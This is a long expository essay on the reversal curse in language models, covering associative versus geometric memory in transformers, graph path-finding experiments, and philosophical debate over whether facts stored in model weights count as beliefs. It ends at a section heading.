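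Research on varied phrasing similarly distinguishes wording from direction. A fact is extractable if the model can give it in answer to a question, not just when continuing the original text. In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model extracts facts better if its pretraining data includes paraphrases of the documents. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, saw the same effect in a Qwen model trained on 1,000 invented biographies. The model answered questions much more accurately when trained on three versions of each biography instead of one.

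Their explanation is that a document and a question about it can require the same next token. "He was employed at" and "Which company did he work for?" both lead to the first word of the company's name, so learning one prediction helps with the other. A reverse question requires the person's name instead. Zhu, Chen and colleagues regard the reversal curse as support for this view. If this view is right, more paraphrases with the name first would help a model name Daphne Barrington's film when asked in new ways, but would not help it name her when asked about the film.

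In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models "simply cannot perform inverse knowledge search". The experiments with invented facts support this conclusion for direct recall. It's too strong as a claim about everything a model can do with its stored facts, because forward checking can find the source when the right candidate is available. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend adding reversed facts to the training documents or retrieving relevant text into the prompt.

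*Latent learning* (2025) connects the second remedy to memory in animals. The title refers to experiments in which rats exploring a maze seemed to learn things that were irrelevant to their goals at the time but could be useful later. The paper proposes that both animals and transformers can use particular experiences more flexibly when they are stored in episodic memory than when they are learned gradually. For a language model, this would mean finding the training sentence about Daphne Barrington and putting it back into the context, where attention lets the model use it in either direction. A text search can find that sentence from the film's title as easily as from her name. The model and the search together could then answer the reverse query even if the reverse link were entirely missing from the weights.

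### Which facts are missing

When a model fails because the wording changed, its weights still contain the fact, but the model can't access it. Jang and colleagues restored the answers without adding anything about the countries, so the weights must already have contained the capitals. They must also have contained the description-first facts that models could recall but not recognize, and the facts needed for two-hop questions that a model answers once researchers move a vector to another layer.

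When training states an invented fact in only one order, the model probably stores no reverse link. Asked in reverse, it gives the correct name no higher probability than a wrong one, and practice with other reversals doesn't help. Models that can answer both ways show signs of separate entries, which suggests that each direction has to be learned. The association is still stored, since the forward entry is enough to recognize the right pair. No experiment has yet ruled out a reverse trace that these methods can't detect.

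For real facts, it is still unclear whether the reverse is missing or only out of reach. The models Seo and Lim tested almost never named the child, but often ranked the right one highest when scoring in reverse, so at least some of the reverse links may exist but be too weak to produce an answer. The models could have learned those links from pretraining sentences that mention the parent first. To find out, researchers would need a model with searchable pretraining text, so they could separate the families that the text describes in both orders from those it describes in only one.

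## Evidence that weights hold more than a list of separate associations

Training changes entity vectors, and several groups of researchers have found small models whose entity vectors contain much of the stored knowledge. The weights of such a model can encode a relation between two entities that never appeared together in training. In the lookup account, by contrast, entity vectors are arbitrary labels. Daphne Barrington's vector contains no information about her film, and a weight matrix has to map one to the other.

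### Two ways to store the same pairs

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, distinguish two kinds of storage by how a model scores entity v as the continuation of entity u. Let Φ(u) be the vector for u. In an associative memory, the score is

Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v).

The vectors are arbitrary and nearly perpendicular, and W is a lookup matrix like M, with one entry for each pair that occurred together in training. In a geometric memory, the score is

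Φ(u)ᵀ Φ(v).

Here the positions of the vectors store the pairs, and no separate matrix is needed. (Both formulas leave out the relation.)

A graph of six entities shows the difference. It contains two films, each with its own director and composer. Daphne Barrington directed one of the films. Training pairs each film with its director and with its composer, in both orders, but never pairs a director with a composer.

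In the associative version, each entity has its own axis, and W has a 1 for every trained pair and zeros elsewhere. In the geometric version, each entity has just two numbers:

- Daphne Barrington (0.595, 0), her film (0.841, 0), its composer (0.595, 0)
- the second director (0, 0.595), his film (0, 0.841), its composer (0, 0.595)

The scores for Daphne Barrington are then:

| Paired with | Associative | Geometric |
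|---|---|---|
| Her film | 1 | 0.50 |
| Her film's composer | 0 | 0.35 |
| The other film's composer | 0 | 0 |

The associative memory gives both composers the same score. The geometric memory prefers the right one, although no training sentence mentioned him with her.

These numbers come from the eigenvectors of W, the vectors that W stretches without turning (or flips, if the eigenvalue is negative). For the director, film and composer of one group, in that order, two eigenvectors matter: p = (1, √2, 1)/2, with eigenvalue √2, and q = (1, −√2, 1)/2, with eigenvalue −√2. That group's part of W is exactly

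√2 ppᵀ − √2 qqᵀ.

The first term adds 0.35 to the score between director and composer, and the second subtracts the same amount. A model that stores the pairs exactly therefore has no link between director and composer, while one that keeps only the first term has the link but stores the pairs less exactly.

This loss of detail gives Daphne Barrington and the composer identical vectors, so the model can't tell them apart. The film also scores higher with itself (0.71) than with its director, so the model would answer a question about the film by repeating its title. Noroozizadeh and colleagues note that other parts of a trained network usually suppress such self-matches.

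The same idea extends to longer chains. The entries of W^ℓ count the routes of ℓ steps between entities, and the eigenvectors of W with the largest eigenvalues dominate W^ℓ. Vectors built from these eigenvectors therefore reflect how many steps apart two entities are.

### Finding a path through a memorised graph

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested this with path-star graphs, where many separate paths of equal length start from one root and each ends in a leaf. Given a leaf, the model must write out the path from the root to it. The hard part is choosing the first node after the root, because the model must already have identified which path leads to the leaf.

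The researchers trained each 12-layer transformer from scratch on a single fixed graph. One graph had 5,000 paths of five nodes, counting the root. Two others had 10,000 paths each, with six nodes per path in one and ten in the other. The training data included every edge in both directions, as two-token sequences, and complete paths for some of the leaves. The researchers tested the models on the remaining leaves. The prompt contained only the leaf and a few blank "pause" tokens for extra computation, so the model had to take the graph from its weights.

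In the original version of the task, which Bachmann and Nagarajan designed, the prompt lists the edges of a new graph each time. The researchers repeated this version with much smaller graphs, of 2, 10 and 20 paths:

| Where the graph is | Number of paths | Root to leaf | Leaf to root |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | 2 to 20 | Chance | Perfect |
| In the weights | 5,000 to 10,000 | Well above chance, up to 100% | Up to 100% |

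With 10,000 paths, a random guess at the first node is right 0.01% of the time. Models with the graph in their weights chose correctly even when the researchers trained them on 75% of the paths to predict only that node. Mamba, a sequence model without attention, could do this too.

So here the gap is reversed, and the model does better with the graph in its weights than in its prompt. When the graph is in the prompt, the model learns a shortcut from next-token training. During training it sees the correct path so far, so it can predict each later node by finding the edge from the previous one. It can then learn to search only from predicting the first node, and a search of several steps is very hard to learn from a single right-or-wrong signal at the end. The model ends up choosing a path at random and following it correctly.

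The two versions aren't a controlled comparison, because one model learns a single graph and thousands of solved paths through it, while the other must learn a procedure that works for any graph. The failure comes from the training objective rather than from attention itself, since a model trained to predict the whole path without seeing its earlier nodes does learn the task with the graph in the prompt. Still, the result shows that transformers don't always reason better with facts in context.

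The success is also hard to explain as a chain of lookups. To choose the first node, a model with an associative memory would have to look up the node before the leaf, then the one before that, and so on back to the root, in one forward pass and without feedback on the intermediate steps. If all the nodes on a path have similar vectors, the model can instead choose the neighbour of the root whose vector is closest to the leaf's.

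The vectors were arranged roughly this way, with a leaf's vector closer to the first node on its own path than to the first nodes of other paths, even on paths the model had never seen in full. When the researchers froze the token vectors at random values so that they couldn't become organised, the transformer had still not learned the task after 50,000 passes through the data. They call this preliminary evidence because it shows only that one training setup failed.

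Training on complete paths might have produced this arrangement, so the researchers also trained models on the edges alone. The leaf and first node of each path still ended up closer together, although in the transformer this pattern was no longer visible when they averaged over all nodes on a path. After further training on paths, these models briefly reached high accuracy, but it usually collapsed.

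Nobody yet knows why training produces this arrangement. The models had room for an ordinary lookup table, and on a tiny graph gradient descent could find one in two steps, while the geometric arrangement took about a hundred. The geometric arrangement isn't clearly more compact either, since a path-star graph has about as many edges as nodes. In a simpler network with no layers between its input and output vectors, the researchers found that training favours the largest eigenvectors even when nothing forces it to find a compact solution. The transformers' vectors were less neatly arranged than the simpler network's, so the researchers conjecture that transformers have the same tendency but mix it with associative storage.

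### Why the model still needed both directions

The geometric score is symmetric because Φ(u)ᵀΦ(v) equals Φ(v)ᵀΦ(u). If a model scored Daphne Barrington and her film this way, training on the forward fact would move their vectors and raise the reverse score by the same amount, though another name might still score higher for the film. No such increase appeared for the invented celebrities.

Yet Noroozizadeh and colleagues had to include reverse edges to get their main result. They compared three kinds of training on the large graphs, always adding examples of the path task itself:

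- With forward edges only, the model struggled to write paths in either direction.
- With reverse edges only, it wrote many paths from leaf to root, mainly on the smaller graphs, but failed from root to leaf.
- With both, it could write paths from root to leaf.

The large transformers therefore did not behave like the simple geometric formula, in which a forward edge also serves as a reverse edge. One reason may be that the many layers between a transformer's input and output vectors can favour one direction even when the vectors are arranged symmetrically.

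The researchers suspect that leaving out the reverse edges harms either the arrangement of the vectors or the model's ability to use it. A test on tiny graphs gives some support to the second possibility, because the vectors still formed an arrangement when training showed each edge in only one direction. The arrangement was weaker for some graphs, though, and the test did not check whether the model could answer reversed questions.

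Using separate input and output vectors also removes the symmetry, because the score is then Φ_in(u)ᵀΦ_out(v), which can change when u and v are swapped. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues used separate vectors, connected nodes no longer had similar vectors, although the model still stored the graph in a structured form. This geometric memory has no built-in symmetry to prevent the reversal curse.

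They accept that associative memory is enough to explain how transformers handle disjoint facts. Geometry seems necessary only when facts depend on one another. The celebrity facts were disjoint, since each name was paired with one description and neither appeared in any other fact. The results of the reversal and graph experiments can therefore both be correct for the facts tested.

### Facts carried by the entity's own vector

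The graph experiments have only one kind of link, but an entity usually takes part in several relations. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) show how one vector could store all of an entity's relations. They assume N subjects and R relations, and each relation randomly assigns every subject a different answer from the same set.

In this construction, the subject's vector has a block of numbers for each relation, and each block encodes the answer. Daphne Barrington's vector might contain one block for her film, another for her birthplace and a third for her spouse. The MLP, which stores none of these facts, receives the vector and the relation from the question, keeps the block for that relation and sets the rest to zero.

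A ReLU neuron can make this selection. Suppose x is a number between 0 and 1 from one of the blocks, and g is 1 if the question asks for that block and 0 otherwise. Then

ReLU(x + g − 1)

returns x for the requested block and 0 for every other block. The same neuron works for any subject, because nothing in it refers to Daphne Barrington.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that vectors with 6R log N + 1 numbers are enough, together with an MLP whose width grows in proportion to R log N. Squaring the number of subjects, N, therefore only about doubles the length of each vector. The facts still take up space, but they are now held in the table of entity vectors. The model needs N such vectors, and its total number of parameters is about the same as in a lookup store.

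Gradient descent found solutions of this kind in small models. Each learned subject vector was close to a sum of contributions, one for each relation. In the most direct test, the researchers froze a trained MLP and gave the subjects new vectors that encoded an entirely different set of facts. The MLP retrieved the new facts without further training, so it couldn't have been storing the old ones as keys and values.

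The editing experiments had already cast doubt on whether an MLP that helps recall facts must also store them, and this adds to that doubt. Damaging the selector would destroy recall even if the selector contained no facts.

The result doesn't transfer directly to GPT-type models, because "Daphne Barrington" takes several tokens and so has no entry of its own in the table of token vectors. The model must build her vector as it reads the name. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the useful structure may then emerge in intermediate layers. If so, the early MLP layers might still store facts about her and look them up as a bundle from her name, and later parts of the model would select from that bundle. This would fit the enrichment and extraction that Geva, Bastings and colleagues observed.

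This kind of geometry also doesn't make facts reversible. The director's vector contains the code for the film, but the film's vector needs its own block for "directed by". Training on the forward fact could fill the block in the director's vector and leave the one in the film's vector empty. This geometry copies information about one entity into the other's vector, whereas the geometry that Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe brings the two entities closer together.

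Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a limit on chains of facts. To answer a k-step question in a single pass, a model can use an MLP whose width grows in proportion to NR, or vectors whose length grows in proportion to Rᵏ log N. With ten relations, the second option requires each subject's vector to support 100 different two-step questions. If the model writes out its steps, vectors of length about R log N + k are enough.

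The limit is consistent with the success on path-star graphs. Ravfogel and colleagues allow the facts to be arbitrary, so the two-step answers follow no pattern that the model could use to compress them. In a path-star graph, every node on a path leads to the same leaf, so one shared direction can represent the whole path.

### One entity with two representations

The strongest evidence that a transformer can learn to reverse facts it was trained on in only one direction comes from *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025). Wang and Sun trained GPT-2-type models on invented facts using six relations and their inverses. The training data included every fact in both directions for one set of entities, and each fact in only one direction for a separate set. They then tested the models on the missing direction.

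The researchers first gave each entity its own single vector instead of a name, so that the models worked directly with what the researchers call concepts. The models ranked all the entities as possible answers, and each model's score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer. A model would score 1 if it always ranked the correct answer first, and 0.5 if it always ranked it second. The scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.975 and were generally higher when there were more entities to train on, and even one-layer models did well.

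Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and surname, with each token shared by ten entities. Accuracy on reversals fell to 0.0%, regardless of the model's depth or whether it used the same vectors for input and output.

Reversal practice can therefore transfer to new facts, though it did not for GPT-3 or for the smaller model that Zhu, Huang and colleagues trained. Wang and Sun used far more practice material, with between 2,500 and 100,000 entities and up to three million training steps. But the amount of practice alone can't explain the difference, because the models with names had 50,000 practice entities and still failed.

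In cognitive science, the "binding problem" is the question of how a brain or network combines scattered information into a single concept. Wang and Sun think transformers have trouble with two parts of it. The first is representing a concept consistently. When the director Daphne Barrington is in the question, the lower layers assemble her name into a vector, but when she is the answer, the upper layers must produce a vector that leads to "Daphne". Next-token training doesn't require these vectors to match, so the model may represent the director it reads about and the director it names as separate entities. Balesni and colleagues suspected a similar mismatch in two-hop questions.

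The second difficulty is that concepts become entangled during learning. Suppose an MLP layer builds the vectors for two entities from the same value vectors vᵢ:

a = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, b = Σᵢ βᵢvᵢ.

The coefficients αᵢ and βᵢ are the neuron activations that each name produces. If these stay fixed, a gradient step with learning rate η changes a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α · β) ∂L/∂b.

The first term is the intended update to a, and the second is a side effect of the update to b. If α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), then ‖α‖² = 2 and α · β = 1, so the gradient for b affects a with half the weight of a's own gradient. Similar names tend to activate the same neurons, so training the model on facts about another Daphne could alter what it has learned about this one.

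To test the first explanation, Wang and Sun changed the training objective so that the model predicted the vector its lower layers computed for the target's name, rather than the name's tokens. An entity then had the same representation in the question and the answer. This produced substantial reversal, though less in deeper models and when more entities shared each token. With twenty entities for each token, some deeper models scored close to zero.

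To test the second, the researchers replaced the last MLP layer of the part that reads names with a memory layer, which gives each name almost its own set of weights. This improved reversal much more than making the model wider, although the wider layers had nearly as many parameters. When they added the memory layer to a model with ordinary next-token training, the model still failed at reversal. Separating the names therefore seems to help only once the model has consistency.

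These results count against the view that a fact trained in one direction can never support the reverse. But the successful designs depended on conditions that don't hold for a language model. The researchers knew where in the model the concept vectors would form, and every name belonged to exactly one entity. The models with the new objective also chose among vectors for known entities instead of writing a name. The scores don't show whether a fact and its reverse share one record, because a model could also use what it learned from the practice facts to store the reverse separately.

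Wang and Sun used the same design for arithmetic puzzles made of several hundred to several thousand facts, such as the value of one quantity or the sum of two others. Their model, with the facts stored in its weights, outperformed two reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the facts in their prompts. This is another case where stored facts can be better for a large search, but it is not a general comparison of weights and context because their model was trained for this kind of problem.

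### Conclusions that no single document states

Pretrained language models can also learn things that are only implicit in their training data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes models fine-tuned on documents that each contained a small piece of evidence. From clues about an unnamed city, one model inferred that the city was Paris and used this to answer other questions. Models trained on single coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. Others, trained only on pairs of numbers x and f(x), could define f and calculate its inverse. The models did all this without examples in the prompt and without writing out their reasoning.

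An associative memory could explain part of this. If each coin flip adds one entry to a matrix, the entries for heads and tails add up in proportion to how often each occurred. The model could then predict heads and tails at the right rates without drawing any conclusion about the coin. But to describe the coin as biased, it must also connect the accumulated evidence to the meaning of "biased", which it learned in pretraining.

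The function experiment comes closest to testing reversal, because the model was trained to go from x to f(x) and then had to go from f(x) back to x. But a function follows a rule, and a model that recognises "add five" can invert it by subtracting five. No rule leads from "A Journey Through Time" to its director. Success with functions is therefore evidence that a model can learn a usable general rule from scattered examples, but not that it stores arbitrary pairs in both directions.

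Connected facts can help a model reverse a fact even without a numerical rule. This may explain why Gemini 1.5 Flash did better than chance at reversing some facts when Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned it on a larger structure of related facts. If a category and its members share several properties, those properties can suggest which member belongs to which category. The model would then be inferring the reversal from stored knowledge, without needing a two-way record of the original sentence.

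### From graphs to language

Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to ordinary text. They used small and medium-sized models without pretraining, and graphs of only a few shapes. Every node was one token, and every link had the same simple format. In ordinary text, a fact about a director can be worded in many ways, and her name is spread over several tokens that also appear in other people's names.

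The models were also trained on each fact far more often than a language model is on most facts. Path-finding improved clearly only after a couple of thousand passes through the same graph, whereas a rare fact may appear only a few times in pretraining text. The geometric account also does not yet explain why language models do so poorly on two-hop questions about facts from separate documents.

The invented celebrities may be an especially poor place to look for geometric memory, because their facts form no wider structure for the vectors to reflect. Real people have relatives, colleagues, home towns and careers that appear together in many texts. That might help explain why the models that Seo and Lim tested ranked a parent's true child well above chance in the reverse direction, although shared surnames clearly helped. Researchers could separate the effect of this wider structure from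 that of surnames by fine-tuning a language model on invented people with unrelated names, some in a dense network of facts and others isolated. They could then compare the two groups on how well the model reverses a fact stated in only one order.

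## What a stored fact would have to do to count as a belief

People often say that a model believes what it learned in training. The gap is a reason to doubt this. Someone who believes that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" can normally say who directed the film and combine the fact with whatever else they know about her. A model trained on the same sentence may be able to do very little of this. The doubt can take the form of an argument:

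1. A belief is available to inference wherever it bears on a question.
2. Facts stored in a model's weights are not available in this way.
3. Therefore, facts stored in a model's weights are not beliefs.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one of the premises. The premise about belief comes from the philosophy of mind, and the premise about models comes from experiments on reversal and two-hop questions.

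### Where the premise about belief comes from

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, starts with mental states that hold information but that few people would call beliefs. Fluent speakers can tell whether a new sentence is grammatical, presumably because their minds store information about grammar, but most of them can't state the rules. Depth perception is another example. Béla Julesz showed people two copies of a random dot pattern, one to each eye. When he had shifted part of one copy sideways, that part seemed to lie in front of the rest or behind it. The visual system must have registered the shift, but the viewers could not report it. Stich calls such states subdoxastic, meaning that they help to produce beliefs without being beliefs.

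Beliefs have two features that these states lack. People can normally become conscious of a belief and report it when asked. Beliefs are also inferentially integrated, or "inferentially promiscuous" in Stich's phrase. Given suitable further beliefs, almost any belief can help a person infer almost any other.

Stich illustrates inferential integration with a rule of grammar. Suppose you believe that if the rule holds, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also believe that the rule holds, you will probably conclude that he is, but you won't draw that conclusion if your mind only stores the rule and uses it to understand speech.

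The premise in the argument is stronger than anything Stich claims. He accepts that people don't draw every inference they could, and that some valid inferences may be psychologically impossible. He also accepts that subdoxastic states can have a few inferential links to beliefs. His distinction is a matter of degree, since beliefs can enter into a huge, varied range of inferences and subdoxastic states only into a narrow, specialised one.

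A weight-stored fact might pass a version of the Chomsky test. Suppose we tell a model that if Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", then the festival was in Oslo, and ask where the festival was. The prompt contains her name, so the model could use a forward lookup to check that the name and title match, as models seem to do on multiple-choice questions. A speaker who reads a grammar rule in a textbook can't check it as directly against the rule stored in her mind. On this test, the stored fact is less isolated than Stich's examples.

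Stich also distinguishes bringing out an existing belief from causing a new one. In experiments by E. H. Hess, men found a girl more attractive in a photograph where her pupils had been enlarged, without knowing why. Some might have noticed the pupils if asked about them, but Stich thinks they would then have formed a new belief. Asking someone for her mother's maiden name, by contrast, brings to mind a belief she already had. The forward query to the model resembles the question about the maiden name. Picking Daphne Barrington from a list of directors is closer to noticing the pupils, because the model may work out the answer only once her name appears in the prompt.

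*The generality of particular thought* explains Gareth Evans's generality constraint, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), as the claim that someone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G or H, and that b or c is F, within some reasonable range. For example, anyone who can think that Daphne Barrington is a director must also be able to think that she is a composer, and that someone else is a director. The paper objects to two arguments for a strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker one.

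Evans's constraint supports the premise about inference only indirectly, because a person can entertain the thought that Daphne Barrington is a composer without believing it or inferring anything from it. The constraint also raises a different problem for stored facts, because it requires thoughts to have parts that a thinker can reuse. Wang and Sun suspect that models represent the person they read about and the person they name as two separate entities. If so, the stored fact may contain no single representation of Daphne Barrington for the model to reuse in other thoughts, which would be a more basic failure than missing an inference.

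### How isolated stored facts are

The reversal curse is weaker evidence of inferential isolation than it first seems. If "Daphne Barrington directed 'A Journey Through Time'" and "'A Journey Through Time' was directed by Daphne Barrington" express the same fact, a model that moves from one to the other infers nothing new. A model that fails the reverse query would then be failing to recall the fact.

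Two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, test inference more directly. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned models on the two facts in separate documents, and the models failed these questions unless they wrote out the steps.

But this isn't true of all stored facts. Models did better when they had learned the second fact in pretraining, and small transformers have combined stored facts without writing out the steps after long training. The evidence therefore supports a narrower premise, that models use invented facts learned in isolation in few inferences unless they write out the steps.

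Success at silent inference would not show that a stored fact is a belief, either. Gilbert Harman, whose view Stich criticises, held that people use sensory stimulation to infer how far away things are, and that inference holds only between beliefs. He therefore treated the stimulation itself as something the perceiver believes. By the same reasoning, any stored fact that a model uses in a two-hop inference would be a belief. Stich agrees that perception may involve inference but denies that inference holds only between beliefs. On his view, a silent two-hop answer could draw on two subdoxastic states.

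### Failing to use what one believes

People also fail to use information that they have. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) begins with the reverse phone books that hackers prized in the early 1980s. These contained the same information as ordinary phone books but were sorted by number, so a hacker could quickly look up who had a given number. The two kinds of phone book differ in which questions a reader can answer without going through every page.

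Human memory can also show the reversal curse. Elga and Rayo imagine a man named Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H, but if someone asks for the name of the person in 23-H, he can't come up with it.

Elga and Rayo argue that we can't describe Jack correctly by saying simply whether he believes that the person in 23-H is named Beatrice Ogden. If he does, we should expect him to answer both questions. If he doesn't, we should expect him to answer neither. They use an access table instead, which lists what information is available to someone in each kind of situation. For a model trained on the sentence with the director's name first, a table based on the earlier experiments would look like this:

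| Situation | Information available |
|---|---|
| Given her name and asked for her film | She directed "A Journey Through Time" |
| Given the film and asked for its director | Nothing relevant |
| Given the film and four names to choose from | She directed it, in most cases |
| Given the training sentence in the prompt | She directed it, whichever way the question runs |

Each situation in an access table must be narrow enough to show what the person can and can't do, but broad enough to reveal a pattern. If every question had its own row, the table would just list the person's answers. The wording effects that Jang and colleagues found make it hard to meet both requirements for models, since an accurate table might need separate rows for sentences and lists.

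Sometimes a thinker already has the information and only needs a hint to use it. Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in "MT". The puzzle isn't easy, even though most readers know how to spell "dreamt". On their account, solving it lets readers use information they already had for a new purpose. Similarly, a model that recalls Daphne Barrington only when her name appears in a list of options has gained access through a hint, without being told the answer.

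These cases count against the claim that beliefs are available whenever they are relevant, since Jack seems to believe something about his neighbour that he can't use at her door. But they don't show that a model has beliefs. A phone book also makes some information easier to find than other information, and nobody thinks it believes what it lists. Elga and Rayo use access tables to predict behaviour only for agents who use information to pursue their goals, so the comparison would fully apply to a model only if it were such an agent.

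Access tables also don't specify how the information is stored. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison with a bookseller whose customers care whether a book arrives quickly, not whether it was in stock or printed to order. A blank row for the reverse query could therefore mean either that the weights contain no link from the film or that they contain one the query doesn't retrieve.

### Divided minds

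Jack is an example of what philosophers call fragmentation. On this view, which goes back to work by David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker in the 1980s, different parts of a mind's information guide different actions. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent a single state of mind as a family of credence functions, one for each choice the person might face. A credence function gives each claim a number for how strongly the person believes it. Elga and Rayo also require local coherence, which ensures that further "obvious" logical consequences become available as the person's attention shifts.

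This partly fits how models behave, since they can usually reverse a fact once they have written it out. But given only the film, they may never write the fact out.

Wolfgang Schwarz considers fragmentation promising but too simple. He discusses a chess player who doesn't notice that a move allows an easy checkmate. The player knows the rules, so the problem is one of access. But it isn't obvious that the player misses the conclusion because the information is split between two separate parts of the mind. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another account of limited access, which is based on how a thinker processes representations.

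The lookup matrix M shows why the distinction matters for models. The information in M is undivided, but the operation of multiplying by the transpose is missing. A memory with separate entries for the two directions would better fit the picture of a divided mind.

*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that philosophers tend to overestimate the sophistication of the states people express in words and underestimate that of nonverbal states. Both kinds of state meet standards such as inferential integration imperfectly, so neither has a better claim to be belief. If this is right, imperfect integration alone doesn't stop a stored fact from being a belief.

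Access is also possible without integration. A blog post that shares Stich's title, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, imagines someone who can consciously judge that a rule of grammar holds but doesn't draw the conclusion about Chomsky. A model that names the film on request but can't use the answer in a two-hop question is somewhat similar, if we set aside whether anything in it is conscious. The stored fact passes the test of report but fails the test of integration, so Stich's two features no longer lead to the same classification.

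### Forward and backward recall in people

Psychologists have measured how well people recall things in each direction. In a free recall test, people study a list of words and then repeat as many as they can in any order. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) presents data from 171 participants. After recalling one word, people tended to continue with a word that had been near it on the list, and more often with a later word than an earlier one.

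An influential model of human memory explains this with a context vector t that changes as the person studies each word:

tᵢ = ρtᵢ₋₁ + βsᵢ.

Here sᵢ is the contribution of word i, β controls how quickly the context changes, and ρ keeps the vector at length 1. In the simplest version, sᵢ is the vector for the word. Suppose the list is "lamp, river, chair". The person stores each word with the context from just before it appeared, so the memory of "chair" includes "river" but the memory of "lamp" does not. Recalling "river" brings its vector back into the context, which now resembles the one stored with "chair". In a fuller version of the model, recalling "river" also restores some of the context in which the person studied it, including "lamp", so backward recall is possible but less likely than forward recall.

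Ji-An and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2's induction heads, which attended more strongly to tokens shortly after a matching token than to those before it. This parallel applies to reading from a prompt, though, not recall from the weights.

Experiments on pairs of words are a better comparison with the invented celebrities, and they make models look less like people. According to Michael Kahana's work on associative symmetry (2002), people who have studied a pair can recall the first word from the second about as well as the second from the first. A person also recalls largely the same pairs in both directions, as one would expect if both relied on one memory. But GPT-3 recalled many invented celebrities in the direction of training and almost none in reverse.

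Recall of well-drilled sequences is more like the reversal curse. Most adults can immediately say which letter follows Q but need longer to say which comes before it. They may recite part of the alphabet to find out, which is a forward search like a model's search through the directors it can name. We would still say that these adults have beliefs about the order of the alphabet.

One-way recall can't by itself disqualify a state from being a belief, since people have it too. But models still don't look much like people, who can usually recall a single arbitrary pair in both directions after studying it. Models fail completely at this.

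### One content or two

Whether the model has one belief that it can't fully use, or has one belief and lacks another, depends on what the content of a belief is. On a coarse-grained view, it is the set of possible situations in which the belief is true. "Daphne Barrington directed the film" and "The film was directed by Daphne Barrington" are true in the same situations, so they have the same content. If answering the forward question is evidence that the model has the belief, and failing the reverse question is evidence that it doesn't, the model seems both to have and to lack the same belief.

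On a fine-grained view, a content also has structure, so two sentences can describe the same situations and still express different contents. The contradiction then disappears. The model believes that Daphne Barrington directed the film but not that the film was directed by her. This fits the lookup account, in which each direction needs its own entry.

Elga and Rayo's example shows why the fine-grained view may not help. They compare two questions made from one sentence:

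- The person in apartment ___ is named "Beatrice Ogden".
- The person in apartment 23-H is named "___".

Jack can answer the first question but not the second, although the completed sentences are identical. Because they have the same structure, a difference in structure can't explain why he gets only one of them right. The same applies to a masked language model that can fill in the film but not the director in "___ directed ___".

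A defender of fine-grained content could include the question in the belief. The model would then believe that the answer to "What did Daphne Barrington direct?" is "A Journey Through Time", but have no corresponding belief about who directed the film. Elga and Rayo point out that this is another form of indexing, because it ties each belief to the situation in which the person can use it. They favour coarse-grained content but think access tables work with either kind.

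Seth Yalcin's account makes belief relative to questions. A question divides the possibilities into groups, one for each answer. "What did Daphne Barrington direct?" groups them by her film, and "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" groups them by the film's director. The model can have an answer to one question but not the other, even if both answers would pick out the same situations. On this account, we have to specify a question when we ask whether the model believes the fact.

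### Dispositions and interpretation

Eric Schwitzgebel would say the model is somewhere between believing and not believing. He thinks that to believe something is to have enough of the dispositions we associate with the belief, including dispositions to answer questions, act, draw conclusions and feel surprise. When someone has some of these and lacks others, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether they believe it, and the most accurate description is a list of what they would do in different circumstances. Elga and Rayo cite his 2001 work as compatible with theirs.

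A model trained on the sentence about Daphne Barrington is disposed to name her film, and often to recognise her in a list, but not to name her when given the film. In most cases it also isn't disposed to use the fact in a two-hop inference without writing out the intermediate step. It may not feel surprise at all. The model is plausibly a case of in-between belief, though a borderline one, because a person missing this many dispositions would probably be confused or forgetful.

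Interpretationism, which Daniel Dennett defended, starts from prediction instead of a list of typical dispositions. Someone who takes what Dennett called the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. On this view, a system has a belief if treating it as a believer lets us reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour, whether or not researchers can find a separate representation of the belief inside it.

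In the Daphne Barrington case, the intentional stance, which treats the model as a believer, predicts the forward answers well but gets the reverse query wrong. An explanation in terms of design, which assumes only that the model has a one-way lookup table, predicts both results correctly, and this weakens the case for attributing a belief. If a model could also explain the fact, defend it and use it to plan a film festival, treating it as a believer would make it much easier to predict. Under interpretationism, a model can therefore count as believing one fact stored in its weights but not another.

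Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a stronger position defended by Cappelen and Dever. Cappelen and Dever think that because we reliably describe models as answering questions, we have good reason to take the description literally. Answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions, so we have reason to attribute those too. The reversal experiments make this argument difficult to apply to particular beliefs. When Lin and colleagues asked the model an open question, it named Cora Bellingham as the director, but it chose Daphne Barrington from a list. It seems to have answered both times, so taking its answers literally would mean attributing to it both the belief that Bellingham is the director and the belief that Barrington is.

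Goldstein and Levinstein find good evidence that models have internal representations, but they see such instability as a reason to doubt that these are beliefs in the everyday sense. David Chalmers proposes looking instead for "generalized propositional attitudes", states that resemble beliefs or desires without all the features these have in people. A fact stored in only one direction might be such a state, though this would leave open how much it has in common with human belief.

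### Four standards for an internal belief

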